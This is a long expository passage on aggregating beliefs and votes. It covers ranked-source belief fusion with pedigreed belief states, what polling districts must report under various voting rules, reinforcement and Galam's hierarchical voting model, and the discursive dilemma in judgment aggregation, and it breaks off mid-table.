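The robot was lucky in both of these cases, because the programmer who told it that there was no overload was wrong about the crash. If her ranking had followed her remark about ripple effects, the robot would have stopped sending for no reason. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann accept that a less reliable source should not always decide where a more reliable one is agnostic, but they argue that it is often better to use the less reliable source's opinion as a default until better information arrives.

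That defence works best when the higher-ranked source lacks information. But the belief states use the same entry for having no opinion and for judging two worlds equally likely. If the technician had good evidence that an overload was exactly as likely as not, the programmer's guess would still break the tie. *Arrovian juntas*, which also allows rankings to leave pairs uncompared, separates indifference from a comparison that the available information leaves undecided. Belief states would need something more than arrows to make this distinction, because they already use all four possible combinations of arrows between two worlds.

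### Why the closure must come last

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann use an example with three worlds to show why dealing with each rank separately fails, though it may seem simpler. Under that method, a centre would combine all the sources at each rank and take the closure there, then let the higher ranks override the lower ones.

Suppose the highest-ranked source puts a and c level with each other and above b. Two lower-ranked sources share a rank, and one of them agrees with the highest-ranked source, while the other puts a and c level but below b. All three sources are therefore agnostic about a and c.

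If the centre combines the two lower-ranked sources first, they conflict about a and b and about b and c. The chain a → b → c gives a → c, and the chain c → b → a gives c → a, so the closure adds a conflict between a and c. The centre then consults the highest-ranked source, which overrides the lower rank on the two pairs that include b. This source is agnostic about a and c, so the conflict between them remains. The centre therefore reports a conflict about a and c even though no source takes a side on that pair and the centre has since rejected the opinions from which it derived the conflict.

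If the centre applies the ranks first, the highest-ranked source decides both pairs that include b, leaving only a → b and c → b. These two relations don't form a chain, so transitive closure adds nothing, and neither a nor c is placed above the other.

### Arrow's conditions, rewritten

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann claim that their rule escapes Arrow's theorem in a satisfactory way, because it meets modified versions of all five conditions:

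| Condition | Arrow's version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| Output | A total preorder | A belief state, which may contain conflicts |
| Inputs | Any combination of total preorders | Any combination of belief states |
| Pareto | If everyone puts x strictly above y, the group does too | If every source has x → y, the result has x → y, perhaps with y → x as well |
| Independence | The group's comparison of x and y depends only on how its members compare them | The same, unless x and y are in conflict in one of the results being compared |
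| Non-dictatorship | No member's strict preferences always prevail | Among equally ranked sources, none has one-way opinions that always stay one-way |

The first two changes achieve closure by making the inputs and the output the same kind of object. The others weaken what the conditions guarantee. For example, the two voters in the first party branch can be treated as equally ranked sources comparing three worlds. One ranks them a, c, b and the other b, a, c. Both have a → c, but they disagree about the other two pairs, so those pairs have arrows in both directions. The chain c → b → a then adds c → a, which puts all three worlds in conflict. The result therefore treats a and c as disputed, even though both sources consider a more likely than c. The modified Pareto condition allows this because a → c is still present, whereas Arrow's original would forbid it.

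The same example violates Arrow's independence condition. Suppose the second source moves b to last place, so that both sources rank the worlds a, c, b. Neither source has changed how it ranks a and c relative to each other, but the result now puts a above c without conflict. The modified condition does not apply because a and c were in conflict before the change.

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann argue that conflict can come from a series of opinions that do not fit together, as well as from direct disagreement about a pair, so detecting it may require looking at worlds outside the pair. This reasonably describes Condorcet's cycle, but it is harder to defend when every source agrees about a pair, because the result then hides the only agreement that a later round could have used.

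Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann apply non-dictatorship only to equally ranked sources, because Arrow's voters were all equal. When ranks differ, the highest-ranked source is a dictator in Arrow's sense, as its opinions always prevail, and they intend this. Among equals, every arrow from every source appears in the result. So one source with b → a is enough to prevent the result from placing a above b without conflict, however many others disagree. Gibbard's oligarchs have the same veto over strict preferences. A source can even spoil an opinion that it shares, as the second source did by placing b first.

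Endriss and Grandi's oligarchy theorem does not apply here, because the closure can add arrows that no source submitted and can make the result for one pair depend on other pairs, but the vetoes still arise.

The rule is therefore only a partial escape from Arrow's theorem. Among equally ranked sources, it produces no more agreement than the Pareto rule, and sometimes less. When it returns a useful ranking, it is often because some sources outrank others, which Arrow's framework does not allow for. Its main advantage comes in later rounds. In the five-voter example, the Pareto rule let the newcomer settle the first branch's disagreements. Under this rule, all three candidates are in conflict after the first branch has voted, and they remain so however the party groups the ballots, because no equally ranked ballot can remove an arrow.

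### Combining the centres' reports

Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann use the term "fusion" for combining the beliefs of several agents, each of which may be a centre or the robot itself. They define the fusion of several agents as a new agent that has all their sources. The new agent's beliefs are the result of applying the two-step rule to the union of those sets of sources. Set union is idempotent, commutative and associative, so fusion is too. A satellite that reports to two centres counts as only one source in the union.

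This definition makes flat aggregation the standard that staged aggregation must meet. The order in which reports arrive cannot affect the answer, because the definition refers only to the sources. But the definition does not specify how the robot can find that answer from the reports it receives. The centres could send every source's belief state, but then there would be little point in combining the belief states on Earth.

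If all the sources have equal rank, the robot needs only the finished reports. It combines the arrows from every report and applies the closure. The centres have already applied the closure to their own sources, but this doesn't change the result. Any chain of arrows within one centre's sources is also a chain among all the sources, so the robot would have added the same arrows itself.

If the sources have different ranks, the robot needs more than the centres' finished reports. Suppose one centre's only source considers a more likely than b, and another centre's only source considers b more likely than a. The robot cannot choose between the reports without knowing which source ranks higher.

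An obvious remedy is to give each centre a rank based on its sources. This works if, for any two centres, every source at one outranks every source at the other. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann give an example with three sources where it fails:

| Source | Rank | Reports to | Beliefs, most likely first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 3 | Second centre | b and c level; a |
| Middle | 2 | First centre | a; b; c |
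| Lower | 1 | Second centre | c; b; a |

The first centre passes on the middle source's ranking, a, b, c. At the second centre, the upper source puts b and c above a but is agnostic between them, so the centre uses the lower source's ranking of c as more likely than b. It therefore reports c, b, a.

With all three sources available, the upper source would again put b and c above a, but the middle source would decide between b and c, so the correct ranking is b, c, a. The robot cannot obtain this by ranking the centres. Ranking the first centre higher gives a, b, c, and ranking the second higher gives c, b, a. If the centres are ranked equally, every pair is in conflict because their rankings are opposite.

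The second centre has no single correct rank because its report combines opinions of very different quality. It should override the first centre on the two pairs that include a, where its opinions come from the upper source, but defer to the first centre on b and c, where its opinion comes from the lower source. Its ranking does not show which source each opinion came from.

### Labelling each opinion with a rank

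The solution is to attach provenance to each arrow instead of each centre. In what Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann call a pedigreed belief state, every arrow that survives the first step has a label giving the rank of the highest-ranked source that supports it. For each pair of worlds, the robot keeps the arrows with the highest label that any centre has sent. In the example, the reports look like this, with ranks in brackets:

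| Pair | First centre | Second centre | Robot keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | a → b (2) | b → a (3) | b → a (3) |
| a and c | a → c (2) | c → a (3) | c → a (3) |
| b and c | b → c (2) | c → b (1) | b → c (2) |

The result is b, c, a, as it should be. The robot keeps the labels, so it can combine this result with a third centre's report in the same way. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann prove that this procedure always gives the same labelled belief state as combining all the sources from scratch.

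The centres label and send the arrows without applying the closure, and the robot applies it only when it needs to use its beliefs. This is because an inference that is correct for one centre's sources may no longer follow when other sources are added. In the example of the spurious conflict, the two lower-ranked sources might report to one centre and the highest-ranked source to another. The first centre would infer a conflict about a and c from its conflicts about a and b and about b and c. If it sent that inference, the robot would keep it, because the other centre is agnostic about a and c. If it sends only the labelled arrows, the other centre's report overrides them all and leaves no chain from which to infer anything.

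Labelling opinions with their sources' ranks cannot fix a rule that applies the closure too early. In another example with the same three sources, Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann suppose that each of two centres receives opinions from the highest-ranked source and one of the lower-ranked ones. Both centres report only the highest-ranked source's opinions, a → b and c → b, labelled with its rank. They would send the same reports if it were their only source. But the rule that closes each rank first produces a conflict between a and c when the lower-ranked sources are included, and no conflict when they are left out. No method of combining the reports could give both results, because the reports are identical in the two cases.

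The labels also work when the robot's three experts report separately. Suppose the technician, who has rank 2, and the manager, who has rank 1, report through one centre, while the programmer, who also has rank 1, reports through another. The first centre's report leaves open whether the crash came with an overload. The second centre wrongly gives "overload only" as the most likely world. The robot keeps the technician's arrows from the worlds with a crash to those without one. It then adopts the programmer's opinion that a crash without an overload is more likely than a crash with one, and records her conflict with the manager about the remaining pair. The robot ends up with the same beliefs as when one centre consulted all three experts, whichever report arrives first.

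Maynard-Zhang, then publishing as Maynard-Reid, and Shoham had already combined pedigreed belief states in *Belief Fusion* (2001) for agents whose sources all had different ranks. They had also shown that a standard form of belief revision is a special case. In an earlier version of their paper, Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann explain that this approach used total preorders and therefore ran into Arrow's theorem when sources were equally reliable. Conflicts allow the labels to work for equal ranks too.

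With n worlds and m sources, storing every source's beliefs takes space proportional to n²m in the worst case, because each source may have an arrow for every ordered pair of worlds. A pedigreed belief state takes space proportional to n² if each label takes a fixed amount. For four worlds and 100 sources, the worst case falls from 1,600 arrows to 16 labelled ones. The robot also computes less because it compares one report from each centre instead of every source's opinion.

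The number of worlds remains a serious obstacle. Twenty components that can each work or fail produce about a million possible worlds and about a trillion ordered pairs of worlds. Labels do not reduce these numbers, and Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann acknowledge that their belief states would need optimisation in practice.

The labels also have to mean the same thing at every centre. If one centre's rank 2 is another's rank 3, the robot will override the wrong opinions. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann assume that all agents share one ranking of the sources, and leave open what to do when agents rank them differently. They also note that a source's credibility may depend on the subject. The technician knows about the feedback system but not the retrieval system, so a single rank may be too high for her opinions on retrieval and too low for those on feedback.

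### Counting supporters as well

Ranks measure the quality of support but not its quantity. If a thousand of the highest-ranked sources have a → b and one has b → a, the rule records a conflict, and it records the same conflict if the numbers are reversed. Suppose almost all of the robot's equally credible sources advise it to move the ship out of an asteroid's path. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann think the robot should often follow the majority in such cases, and they extend the rule to allow this.

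In the extended rule, the highest rank with any opinion about a pair still decides, however many lower-ranked sources disagree. The centre sets a threshold, p, and keeps an arrow only if at least a proportion p of all the sources at that rank have it. A source that is agnostic about the pair therefore counts against both arrows. A threshold of 0 keeps every arrow that has any supporter, which gives the original rule, and a threshold of 1 requires unanimity.

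Voting makes it harder to ensure that the output is a belief state. With equally ranked sources, a threshold of 0 preserves modularity but not transitivity, and unanimity preserves transitivity but not modularity. If there are at least three worlds, every threshold in between gives a result with neither property for some sources. The transitive closure is no longer enough, so Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann add a modular closure, which places each world as high as the surviving arrows allow and then adds arrows between the resulting layers. If two worlds in a layer conflict, the whole layer becomes a conflict.

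The modular closure can add opinions with little support. In one of their examples, a third of the sources rank the worlds a, b, c, a third rank them b, c, a, and a third put b first, with a and c level. If the threshold is above two-thirds, only b → c survives. World a is then level with both b and c even though b is above c, so the set of arrows is not modular. Nothing is above a, so the modular closure puts it in the top layer with b and adds a → c. Only a third of the sources rank a above c, and another third rank c above a.

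A threshold can also bring back the confusion between indifference and conflict. If two equally ranked sources disagree about a and b, and an arrow is kept only when more than half the sources support it, neither arrow is kept. The result looks the same as if both sources had been agnostic. Anyone who receives only this belief state can't tell the two cases apart, which is the same problem the regional party committee has.

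The robot can avoid that problem if the centres send the votes as well as the outcome, but it then needs to know who cast them. Suppose satellites A and B report to one centre, and satellites B and C to another. All three have the same rank. A and C have x → y, and B has y → x. Each centre counts one satellite for each opinion. If the robot adds the counts, it gets a tie of two against two, because it counts B twice. Two of the three satellites support x → y, so that arrow should survive.

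This problem arises because a vote that appears twice is added twice. It did not arise with ranks alone, because the highest of several ranks stays the same if one of them is repeated. To prevent double counting, the centres must send a set of source identifiers for each opinion, and the robot takes the union of these sets before counting. It then finds that A and C support x → y and only B supports y → x.

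The centres must also send opinions that fall below the threshold, since another centre may have enough votes to bring them above it. And they must list all their sources at each rank, including those with no opinion on any pair, because the robot needs the total to calculate each proportion. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann call the complete record a support pedigreed belief state.

This record takes space proportional to at most n²r + m, where r is the largest number of sources that share a rank. If every source has a different rank, r is 1 and the record is little larger than a pedigreed belief state. If all the sources share one rank, r is m and the worst case is proportional to n²m, the same as if the centres sent every source's beliefs. If no source reports to more than one centre, the robot can add the counts and does not need the identifiers.

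## Polling districts that report to a central count

In a public election, each voter has equal weight and belongs to a single polling district, so the central office doesn't need the labels that the robot needed. But the districts still have to send the right figures for the result to match a flat count of all the ballots.

Suppose two districts with 100 voters each choose between A and B. A wins the first by 51 to 49, and B wins the second by 90 to 10. If the districts report only their winners, the central count is a tie, but if they report their vote totals, B wins by 139 to 61.

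### What each voting rule needs

With more than two candidates, the figures a district should send depend on the voting rule. *Compiling the Votes of a Subelectorate* (Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues, 2009) works out what districts must send under several common rules. The simplest are scoring rules, which give a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot. Plurality voting gives one point for first place and none for the rest. With five candidates, the Borda count gives 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Under either rule, each district sends five totals, one per candidate, and the centre adds them.

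Other rules compare the candidates two at a time. For these, a district reports two counts for each pair of candidates A and B: how many voters rank A above B, and how many rank B above A. With five candidates, that makes 20 counts. If every ballot ranks all five, the district can report just ten counts, one per pair, and the number of ballots, since everyone who does not rank A above B ranks B above A.

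The centre needs the margin of each pairwise contest in a district, so the district cannot save space by reporting only the winners. *Voting Compilation Revisited* (Chevaleyre, Lang and Maudet, 2026) shows why this is true even under Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate who wins the most contests, regardless of margin. If A has beaten B by two votes to one and two more ballots arrive for B, B wins by three to two. If A had beaten B by three to none, the same two ballots would leave A ahead. A district's own ranking of the candidates is also insufficient, because it does not show how close each contest was.

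| District's report | Size for five candidates | Rules for which it is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Winner | 1 name | None of the usual ones |
| District's own ranking | 1 of 120 rankings | None of the usual ones |
| First-place counts | 5 numbers | Plurality |
| Point totals | 5 numbers | Borda count |
| Pairwise counts | 20 numbers | Copeland's rule and others based on pairwise majorities |
| Pairwise and first-place counts | 25 numbers | Plurality with a runoff between the top two |
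| How often each candidate took each place | 25 numbers | Every scoring rule |
| Each candidate against each set of rivals | 80 numbers | Instant-runoff voting |
| Complete ballots | Up to 120 numbers | Every rule that treats all voters alike |

Complete ballots make the largest report because there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to rank five candidates, and the district must report how many voters chose each ranking. A few rules need all of these counts, including the modal rule, which elects the candidate at the top of the most common ranking.

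At the other extreme, Chevaleyre and colleagues describe a rule that requires each district to report only its winner. The candidates have a fixed order of priority, and the winner is the highest-priority candidate whom at least one voter ranks first. The centre picks the highest-priority candidate among the district winners. This is a poor way to run an election, though, because one ballot can outweigh all the others.

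### Why instant-runoff voting needs more

Under instant-runoff voting, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots goes to the next surviving candidate on it. This repeats until one candidate is left. Who drops out depends on the ballots from all districts, so no district can work it out alone, and each district's report must cover every possible set of survivors.

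Chevaleyre and colleagues show that it is enough for a district to report, for each candidate and each set of rivals, how many ballots rank the candidate above all of those rivals. With five candidates, each has four rivals, who form 16 sets including the empty one, so the district reports 5 × 16 = 80 numbers. These include the first-place counts and the pairwise counts. Some of the 80 can be calculated from others, because the first choices among any group of remaining candidates must add up to the number of ballots.

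Chevaleyre and colleagues also prove that the centre needs at least this much information. Suppose two batches of ballots differ in one of these numbers, such as A's first choices once D and E have gone. They construct further ballots that eliminate D and E first and then leave A and a rival so close that the difference decides which of them drops out. The survivor then wins, so a summary that treated the two batches as the same would give the wrong winner in one case.

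With five candidates, the difference is small: a district needs 20 pairwise counts for Copeland's rule and 80 numbers for instant-runoff voting. With ten candidates, it needs 10 totals for plurality or the Borda count, 90 pairwise counts for Copeland's rule, and 5,120 numbers for instant-runoff voting, which is still far fewer than the 3.6 million possible complete rankings.

A centre can avoid the large report if the districts keep their ballots and answer in rounds. Each district first sends five first-place counts, then four once the centre has announced who is out, then three, then two, for a total of 14 numbers, but every district must wait for the slowest one in each round. Similarly, Chevaleyre and colleagues point out that plurality with a runoff needs a larger one-off summary than the Borda count, but less communication overall when the parties can exchange several messages.

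### The smallest summary that suffices

The compilation complexity of a voting rule is the smallest number of bits that can summarise a batch of votes so that the centre can still find the winner whatever votes arrive later. Two batches of the same size are equivalent if adding the same further votes to each always gives the same winner. Only batches that are not equivalent need different summaries, so the compilation complexity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes of equivalent batches, rounded up.

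Under plurality, two batches of ballots are equivalent exactly when their first-place counts match. With 1,000 ballots and five candidates, there are about 42 billion possible sets of counts, so a district can report its counts in 36 bits. Borda scores need at most 48 bits and pairwise counts at most 100, while a tally of complete rankings needs about 540.

Chevaleyre and colleagues found how these sizes grow with the number of candidates, m, and the number of ballots, k. The table gives the approximate growth when k is much larger than m and, for instant-runoff voting, much larger than 2ᵐ.

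| Rule | Growth of the smallest summary |
|---|---|
| Plurality | m log(k/m) |
| Borda count | m log(km) |
| Copeland's rule and similar pairwise rules | m² log k |
| Plurality with a runoff | m² log k |
| Instant-runoff voting | Between 2ᵐ log(k/2ᵐ) and m times that |

In *Compilation Complexity of Common Voting Rules* (2010), Xia and Conitzer corrected small errors in two of the proofs that these summaries can't be much shorter, those for the Borda count and for pairwise rules. They also asked what happens if the centre knows how many votes are still to come. In their example, A has ten first choices, B has three, and four votes remain. B cannot win, and couldn't win even with five first choices. The district can therefore raise B's score to five and subtract five from both, leaving A with five and B with none.

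The size of such a summary depends on the number of votes outstanding, not the number already received. If the centre knows both numbers, it can use whichever kind of summary is shorter. Xia and Conitzer prove that this is close to the best possible for most of the common voting rules, provided that both batches of votes are somewhat larger than the number of candidates. They left instant-runoff voting for later work.

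Chevaleyre and colleagues are more concerned with whether voters can check the result than with storing a few thousand numbers per district, which costs little. Party observers can verify five totals at a polling station, newspapers can print them, and any reader can add them up. All of this is much harder with a table of 5,120 entries. Xia and Conitzer add that a summary can protect privacy by letting officials discard the record of who cast which vote, but this may make the winner harder to verify later.

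### When the districts agree

A centre that receives only winners might still hope to be right when all the districts elect the same candidate. The reinforcement condition guarantees this. Let f(P) be the set of winners, including ties, that a rule selects from a batch of ballots P. *Rank Aggregation Using Scoring Rules* (2022) defines reinforcement for two batches P and P′ as follows:

f(P + P′) = f(P) ∩ f(P′), whenever the two sets have a member in common

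If A and B tie for first in one district and A alone wins the other, A alone must win when the districts merge. Scoring rules satisfy this condition because they add up points. A candidate with the most points in both districts also has the most in total, and anyone with fewer points than that candidate in either district has a lower total.

Instant-runoff voting does not satisfy it, as two districts with nine voters each can show:

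| Ballot, best first | District 1 | District 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First to drop out | B | C | C |
| Final round | A 5, C 4 | A 5, B 4 | B 10, A 8 |

A wins both districts but loses the election when the ballots are merged, an example of the multiple-districts paradox. In District 1, C reaches the final round, so the second choices of the four voters who rank C first are never counted. In the merged count, C is eliminated first, and those four ballots transfer to B, who wins.

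The economist Peyton Young proved in 1975 that, among rules that treat all voters alike, the scoring rules are exactly those that satisfy reinforcement, neutrality and continuity. Neutrality means that the rule treats all candidates alike. Continuity means that if one district is copied enough times, the ballots of another district can at most break ties among the first district's winners. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) lists both among the conditions that researchers commonly use for such results.

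These conditions don't determine how many points each position earns, or even require a higher position to earn more. Further conditions can single out one scoring rule. According to *A generalization to networks of Young's characterization of the Borda rule* (2022), if each voter names one candidate, plurality is the only rule that treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, satisfies reinforcement, and elects the candidate named when there is only one voter.

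Condorcet's principle requires a rule to elect any candidate who beats each of the others in a pairwise majority vote. Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, observe that every scoring rule sometimes violates this. They also proved, as *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) reports, that no rule for choosing winners can satisfy both Condorcet's principle and reinforcement. Nine voters are enough to show the conflict. In District 1, two voters rank the candidates A, B, C and one ranks them B, C, A. In District 2, two voters rank them A, C, B, two rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, A, C.

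| Contest | District 1 | District 2 | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2–1 | 2–4 | 4–5 |
| A against C | 2–1 | 4–2 | 6–3 |
| B against C | 3–0 | 2–4 | 5–4 |

A beats both rivals in District 1, so Condorcet's principle requires A to win there. District 2 has a cycle, but the rule still has to elect someone. If A is among the winners in District 2, reinforcement requires A to be the only winner when the districts are merged. But B beats both rivals in the merged election, so Condorcet's principle requires B to win. If the rule elects only B or C in District 2, renaming the candidates in District 1 gives the same contradiction, because each candidate has the same place in the cycle.

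Young and Levenglick found that the two principles are compatible if the rule returns rankings instead of winners. Reinforcement then applies only when the districts' results share a complete ranking. Kemeny's rule is the only rule that satisfies both principles as well as neutrality and the Pareto property. It chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons on the ballots. The number of agreements is a sum over voters, so a ranking that scores highest in both districts scores highest overall.

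In the nine-voter example, Kemeny's rule gives the ranking ABC in District 1 and a three-way tie between ACB, CBA and BAC in District 2. A is a winner in both districts, but the districts have no complete ranking in common, so B can come first in the merged ranking without violating reinforcement. Kemeny's rule can therefore still produce the multiple-districts paradox if only the winners are compared.

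Adding over voters is important here. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules, and their properties* (2015) proves a similar result for groups that vote on several connected propositions. Rules that minimise the total distance from the members' opinions satisfy reinforcement. A rule that minimises the largest distance from any one member fails it when distance is the number of propositions on which the member and the collective result differ.

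### Majorities of majorities

Reinforcement doesn't determine the result when districts disagree, and many institutions give each district a single vote at the next level. Suppose 27 voters form nine groups of three. Each group elects a delegate by majority vote, the nine delegates form three groups that do the same, and the final three delegates decide by majority. To win, a party needs two of the final three delegates. Each of those needs the votes of two first-round delegates, and each first-round delegate needs two voters, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 voters can defeat the other 19.

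With ten levels, a party can win with as little as (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7 per cent, of the voters. If each group reported its vote counts to the next level instead of sending one delegate, the larger party would win however many levels there were.

Eight voters win in only 2,187 of the 2,220,075 ways to arrange them among the 27 places, or about one in a thousand. Such a win is a serious risk if a party can draw the boundaries, but not if the groups form at random.

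Random grouping in threes favours the majority. If a share p of voters support a party, the chance that a random group of three elects a delegate from that party is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). A party with 55 per cent of the voters can expect about 57 per cent of the first-round delegates, 61 per cent of the second and 66 per cent of the third.

The physicist Serge Galam studied hierarchies in which the groups can tie. In one version of his model, voters form random groups of four and choose between a challenger and the party in power. A two-two tie goes to the party in power, so the challenger needs at least three votes. The chance of winning a group is the chance of four supporters plus the chance of exactly three:

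f(p) = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) = 4p³ − 3p⁴

The delegates then form random groups of four and vote in the same way, so f gives the challenger's expected share at each level from the share below. The change from one level to the next is:

f(p) − p = p(1 − p)(3p² − p − 1)

For any share between 0 and 1, the first two factors are positive, so the sign of the last one determines whether the challenger gains or loses. It equals zero at p = (1 + √13)/6, which is about 0.768. The challenger's share shrinks at every level if it is below this threshold and grows if it is above.

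| Level | Challenger starts with 70% | Challenger starts with 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | 70% | 80% |
| First delegates | 65% | 82% |
| Second | 57% | 85% |
| Third | 42% | 89% |
| Fourth | 20% | 94% |
| Fifth | 3% | 98% |

In a tall enough hierarchy, a challenger therefore needs more than about 77 per cent of the vote to win, and a party in power is almost certain to survive with more than about 23 per cent. This can happen without gerrymandering or miscounted votes.

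The calculation multiplies the four members' probabilities, which is correct only if each group is an independent random sample. Real districts group neighbours, who often vote alike, and delegates often come up through a party or region. The true threshold could be much higher or lower depending on how supporters cluster, as in the example of the eight voters out of 27.

The 77 per cent threshold also comes from the tie rule. If a coin toss settled ties, the challenger's chance of winning a group of four would be p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) + 3p²(1 − p)². This simplifies to 3p² − 2p³, the same as for groups of three, and the threshold is 50 per cent. The tie rule matters most in small groups because they tie more often. A group of four ties 37.5 per cent of the time when the electorate is evenly divided. With groups of six the threshold falls to about 65 per cent, and for districts with thousands of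 voters it would be close to 50 per cent. Most real hierarchies are short, and after three levels of groups of four under the original tie rule, a challenger with 70 per cent support still has a 42 per cent chance of winning the top position.

Galam suggested that the model might help explain the collapse of the communist parties of Eastern Europe, since slow change among ordinary members could stay invisible at the top until it passed the threshold. But higher officials in those parties strongly influenced who was promoted, whereas the model assumes that every group elects its delegate freely. It also gives people only two options, assumes that neither they nor their delegates change their minds, and leaves out bargaining and abstention. A sudden collapse after years of apparent stability is consistent with Galam's explanation, but also with simpler ones, such as people hiding their views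 until it was safe to express them.

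## A board that decides connected questions one after another

The polling districts could always match a flat count by sending enough figures to the centre. More figures may not help a group that votes on several connected questions, because even a flat count of every vote can give contradictory answers.

Suppose a block of flats has several residents' boards, and a building committee combines their views. One board has three members, who must judge three propositions:

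- p: The roof is unsafe.
- p → q: If the roof is unsafe, the residents should replace it this year.
- q: The residents should replace the roof this year.

In classical logic, p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. Here p is "the roof is unsafe" and q is "the roof should be replaced". The chair thinks the roof is unsafe and wants to replace it. The treasurer agrees it is unsafe but thinks repairs would be enough. The surveyor would replace an unsafe roof but considers this one sound.

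| | p | p → q | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | yes | yes | yes |
| Treasurer | yes | no | no |
| Surveyor | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's first two answers imply that the residents should replace the roof, and its third is that they should not.

*Introduction to Judgment Aggregation* (Grossi and Pigozzi, 2012) traces the problem to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who found it in courts with several judges. A defendant is liable for breach of contract only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges may accept each condition while a majority rejects liability, because different judges doubt different conditions. The philosopher Philip Pettit recognised that any group voting on connected propositions can face the same problem, and named it the discursive dilemma.

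### Why the answers cannot enter a second round

A judgment set is the set of propositions, from a fixed list, that a person or group accepts. The building committee's rule takes only judgment sets that are consistent and complete, where a complete set contains either the proposition or its negation for every proposition on the list. The board's majority result is complete but inconsistent, so the rule cannot take it as input. Grossi and Pigozzi point out that majority voting on separate propositions is not an aggregation function under their definition, because some of its results are not judgment sets of the permitted kind.

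The committee could agree to accept inconsistent reports, but it could not reason from them, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. The board's first two answers imply q, so either q is true or the residents should sell the building. The board also rejects q, so the residents should sell the building. The same argument would also prove that they should keep it.

A committee that read only part of the report would avoid the contradiction, but its conclusion would depend on which part it read. It would support a new roof if it read only the first two answers and oppose one if it read only the last.

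### Which connections cause the problem

The trouble comes from sets of three or more propositions that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection from them can. Logicians call such sets minimally inconsistent. One example is p, p → q and not-q. On a board with an odd number of members, any two majorities share at least one member, so the board cannot accept two contradictory propositions by majority unless some member accepts both. Three majorities may have no member in common. On the roof board, the chair and treasurer accept p, the chair and surveyor accept p → q, and the treasurer and surveyor accept not-q.

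In 2002 Pettit and the political theorist Christian List proved that other voting rules have the same problem. Their theorem concerns lists that contain p, q and a compound of them, such as "p and q" or p → q. No rule for two or more people meets all four of these conditions:

- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every combination of complete and consistent judgment sets.
- *Collective rationality*: its result is always complete and consistent.
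- *Anonymity*: it gives every member's vote the same weight.
- *Systematicity*: if the same members accept two propositions, the group gives both the same verdict, and this pattern of support has the same effect in every vote.

The roof board's votes are enough to prove this for three members. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the verdict on a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. If two votes suffice for acceptance, one vote cannot, because the group would then accept both p and not-p. The group therefore accepts p and p → q but rejects q, which is inconsistent. If two votes do not suffice, completeness means that one vote must. The group then accepts not-p and rejects p → q, which is inconsistent because p → q can be false only if p is true.

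Later theorems do not assume anonymity, and they show that the rule must be a dictatorship. Franz Dietrich and List proved one such theorem using only systematicity and unanimity, the condition that the group accepts whatever all its members accept. Their theorem requires a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions. It also requires a minimally inconsistent set, of any size, that becomes consistent when two of its members are negated. The roof board's set meets this second requirement, since negating p and not-q gives not-p, p → q and q, which are consistent.

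This extra requirement excludes lists such as p, q and "p if and only if q". Suppose three people judge those propositions, and the group accepts each one that an odd number of them accept. The result is always consistent, and the rule is systematic, unanimous and anonymous. However, a proposition that passes with one supporter fails if it gains a second. If a theorem assumes that extra support never hurts a proposition, instead of assuming unanimity, a three-way conflict is enough to force a dictatorship.

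Systematicity is demanding because it requires the same voting rule for a claim about a roof as for a decision to spend money on it. Many theorems use the weaker condition of independence. Under independence, the verdict on each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, but different propositions may need different levels of support. The roof board can meet this condition without a dictator. For example, it could require all three votes to accept p, but only one vote to accept each of p → q and q. Its result would always be consistent, and it would not matter whether members voted together or in subgroups. But on the votes above, the board would decide that the roof is safe and also decide to replace it, a combination no member proposed.

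A list of propositions is path-connected if a chain of inferences leads from any proposition on it to any other, where each step may use further propositions from the list as assumptions. If a list has this property as well as the other connections, any rule that satisfies independence and unanimity is a dictatorship. Comparisons among three candidates are path-connected, and Dietrich and List used this result to derive a version of Arrow's theorem for strict rankings.

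Nagai and Ono (2026), in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, found that dictatorship can also follow when every proposition is about what must or may be the case, even if all the propositions come from one basic claim. In one of their settings, the propositions amount to claims that something holds throughout various stretches of a ring. If it holds throughout two stretches that together cover a third stretch, it must hold throughout the third as well. These overlaps link all the propositions, and any rule that respects unanimity and treats acceptance and rejection alike is then dictatorial.

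A group can avoid inconsistency by giving up completeness. If no minimally inconsistent set has more than k propositions, the group can accept only propositions supported by more than (k − 1)/k of its members. For the roof propositions, k is three, so a nine-member board would need seven votes. This is the same threshold that prevented cycles among three candidates, and it works for the same reason. The board may still fail to accept what follows from the propositions it accepts. If seven members accept p and seven accept p → q, as few as five may accept q, which leaves the board without a view on replacing the roof.

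### Earlier decisions that bind later ones

Groups rarely vote on everything at once, which suggests another remedy. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002, published in a journal in 2004), List studied groups that consider propositions one at a time. If earlier decisions imply an answer to the next question, the group adopts that answer. Otherwise it follows its initial view, which may be the majority's. The result is always consistent because the group never accepts anything that contradicts its earlier decisions.

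The roof board can vote on its three propositions in six orders, but only the choice of the last proposition affects the result:

| Order | The majority decides | The last answer must be | Whose judgment set wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, p → q, q | yes, yes | yes to q | Chair's |
| p, q, p → q | yes, no | no to p → q | Treasurer's |
| p → q, q, p | yes, no | no to p | Surveyor's |

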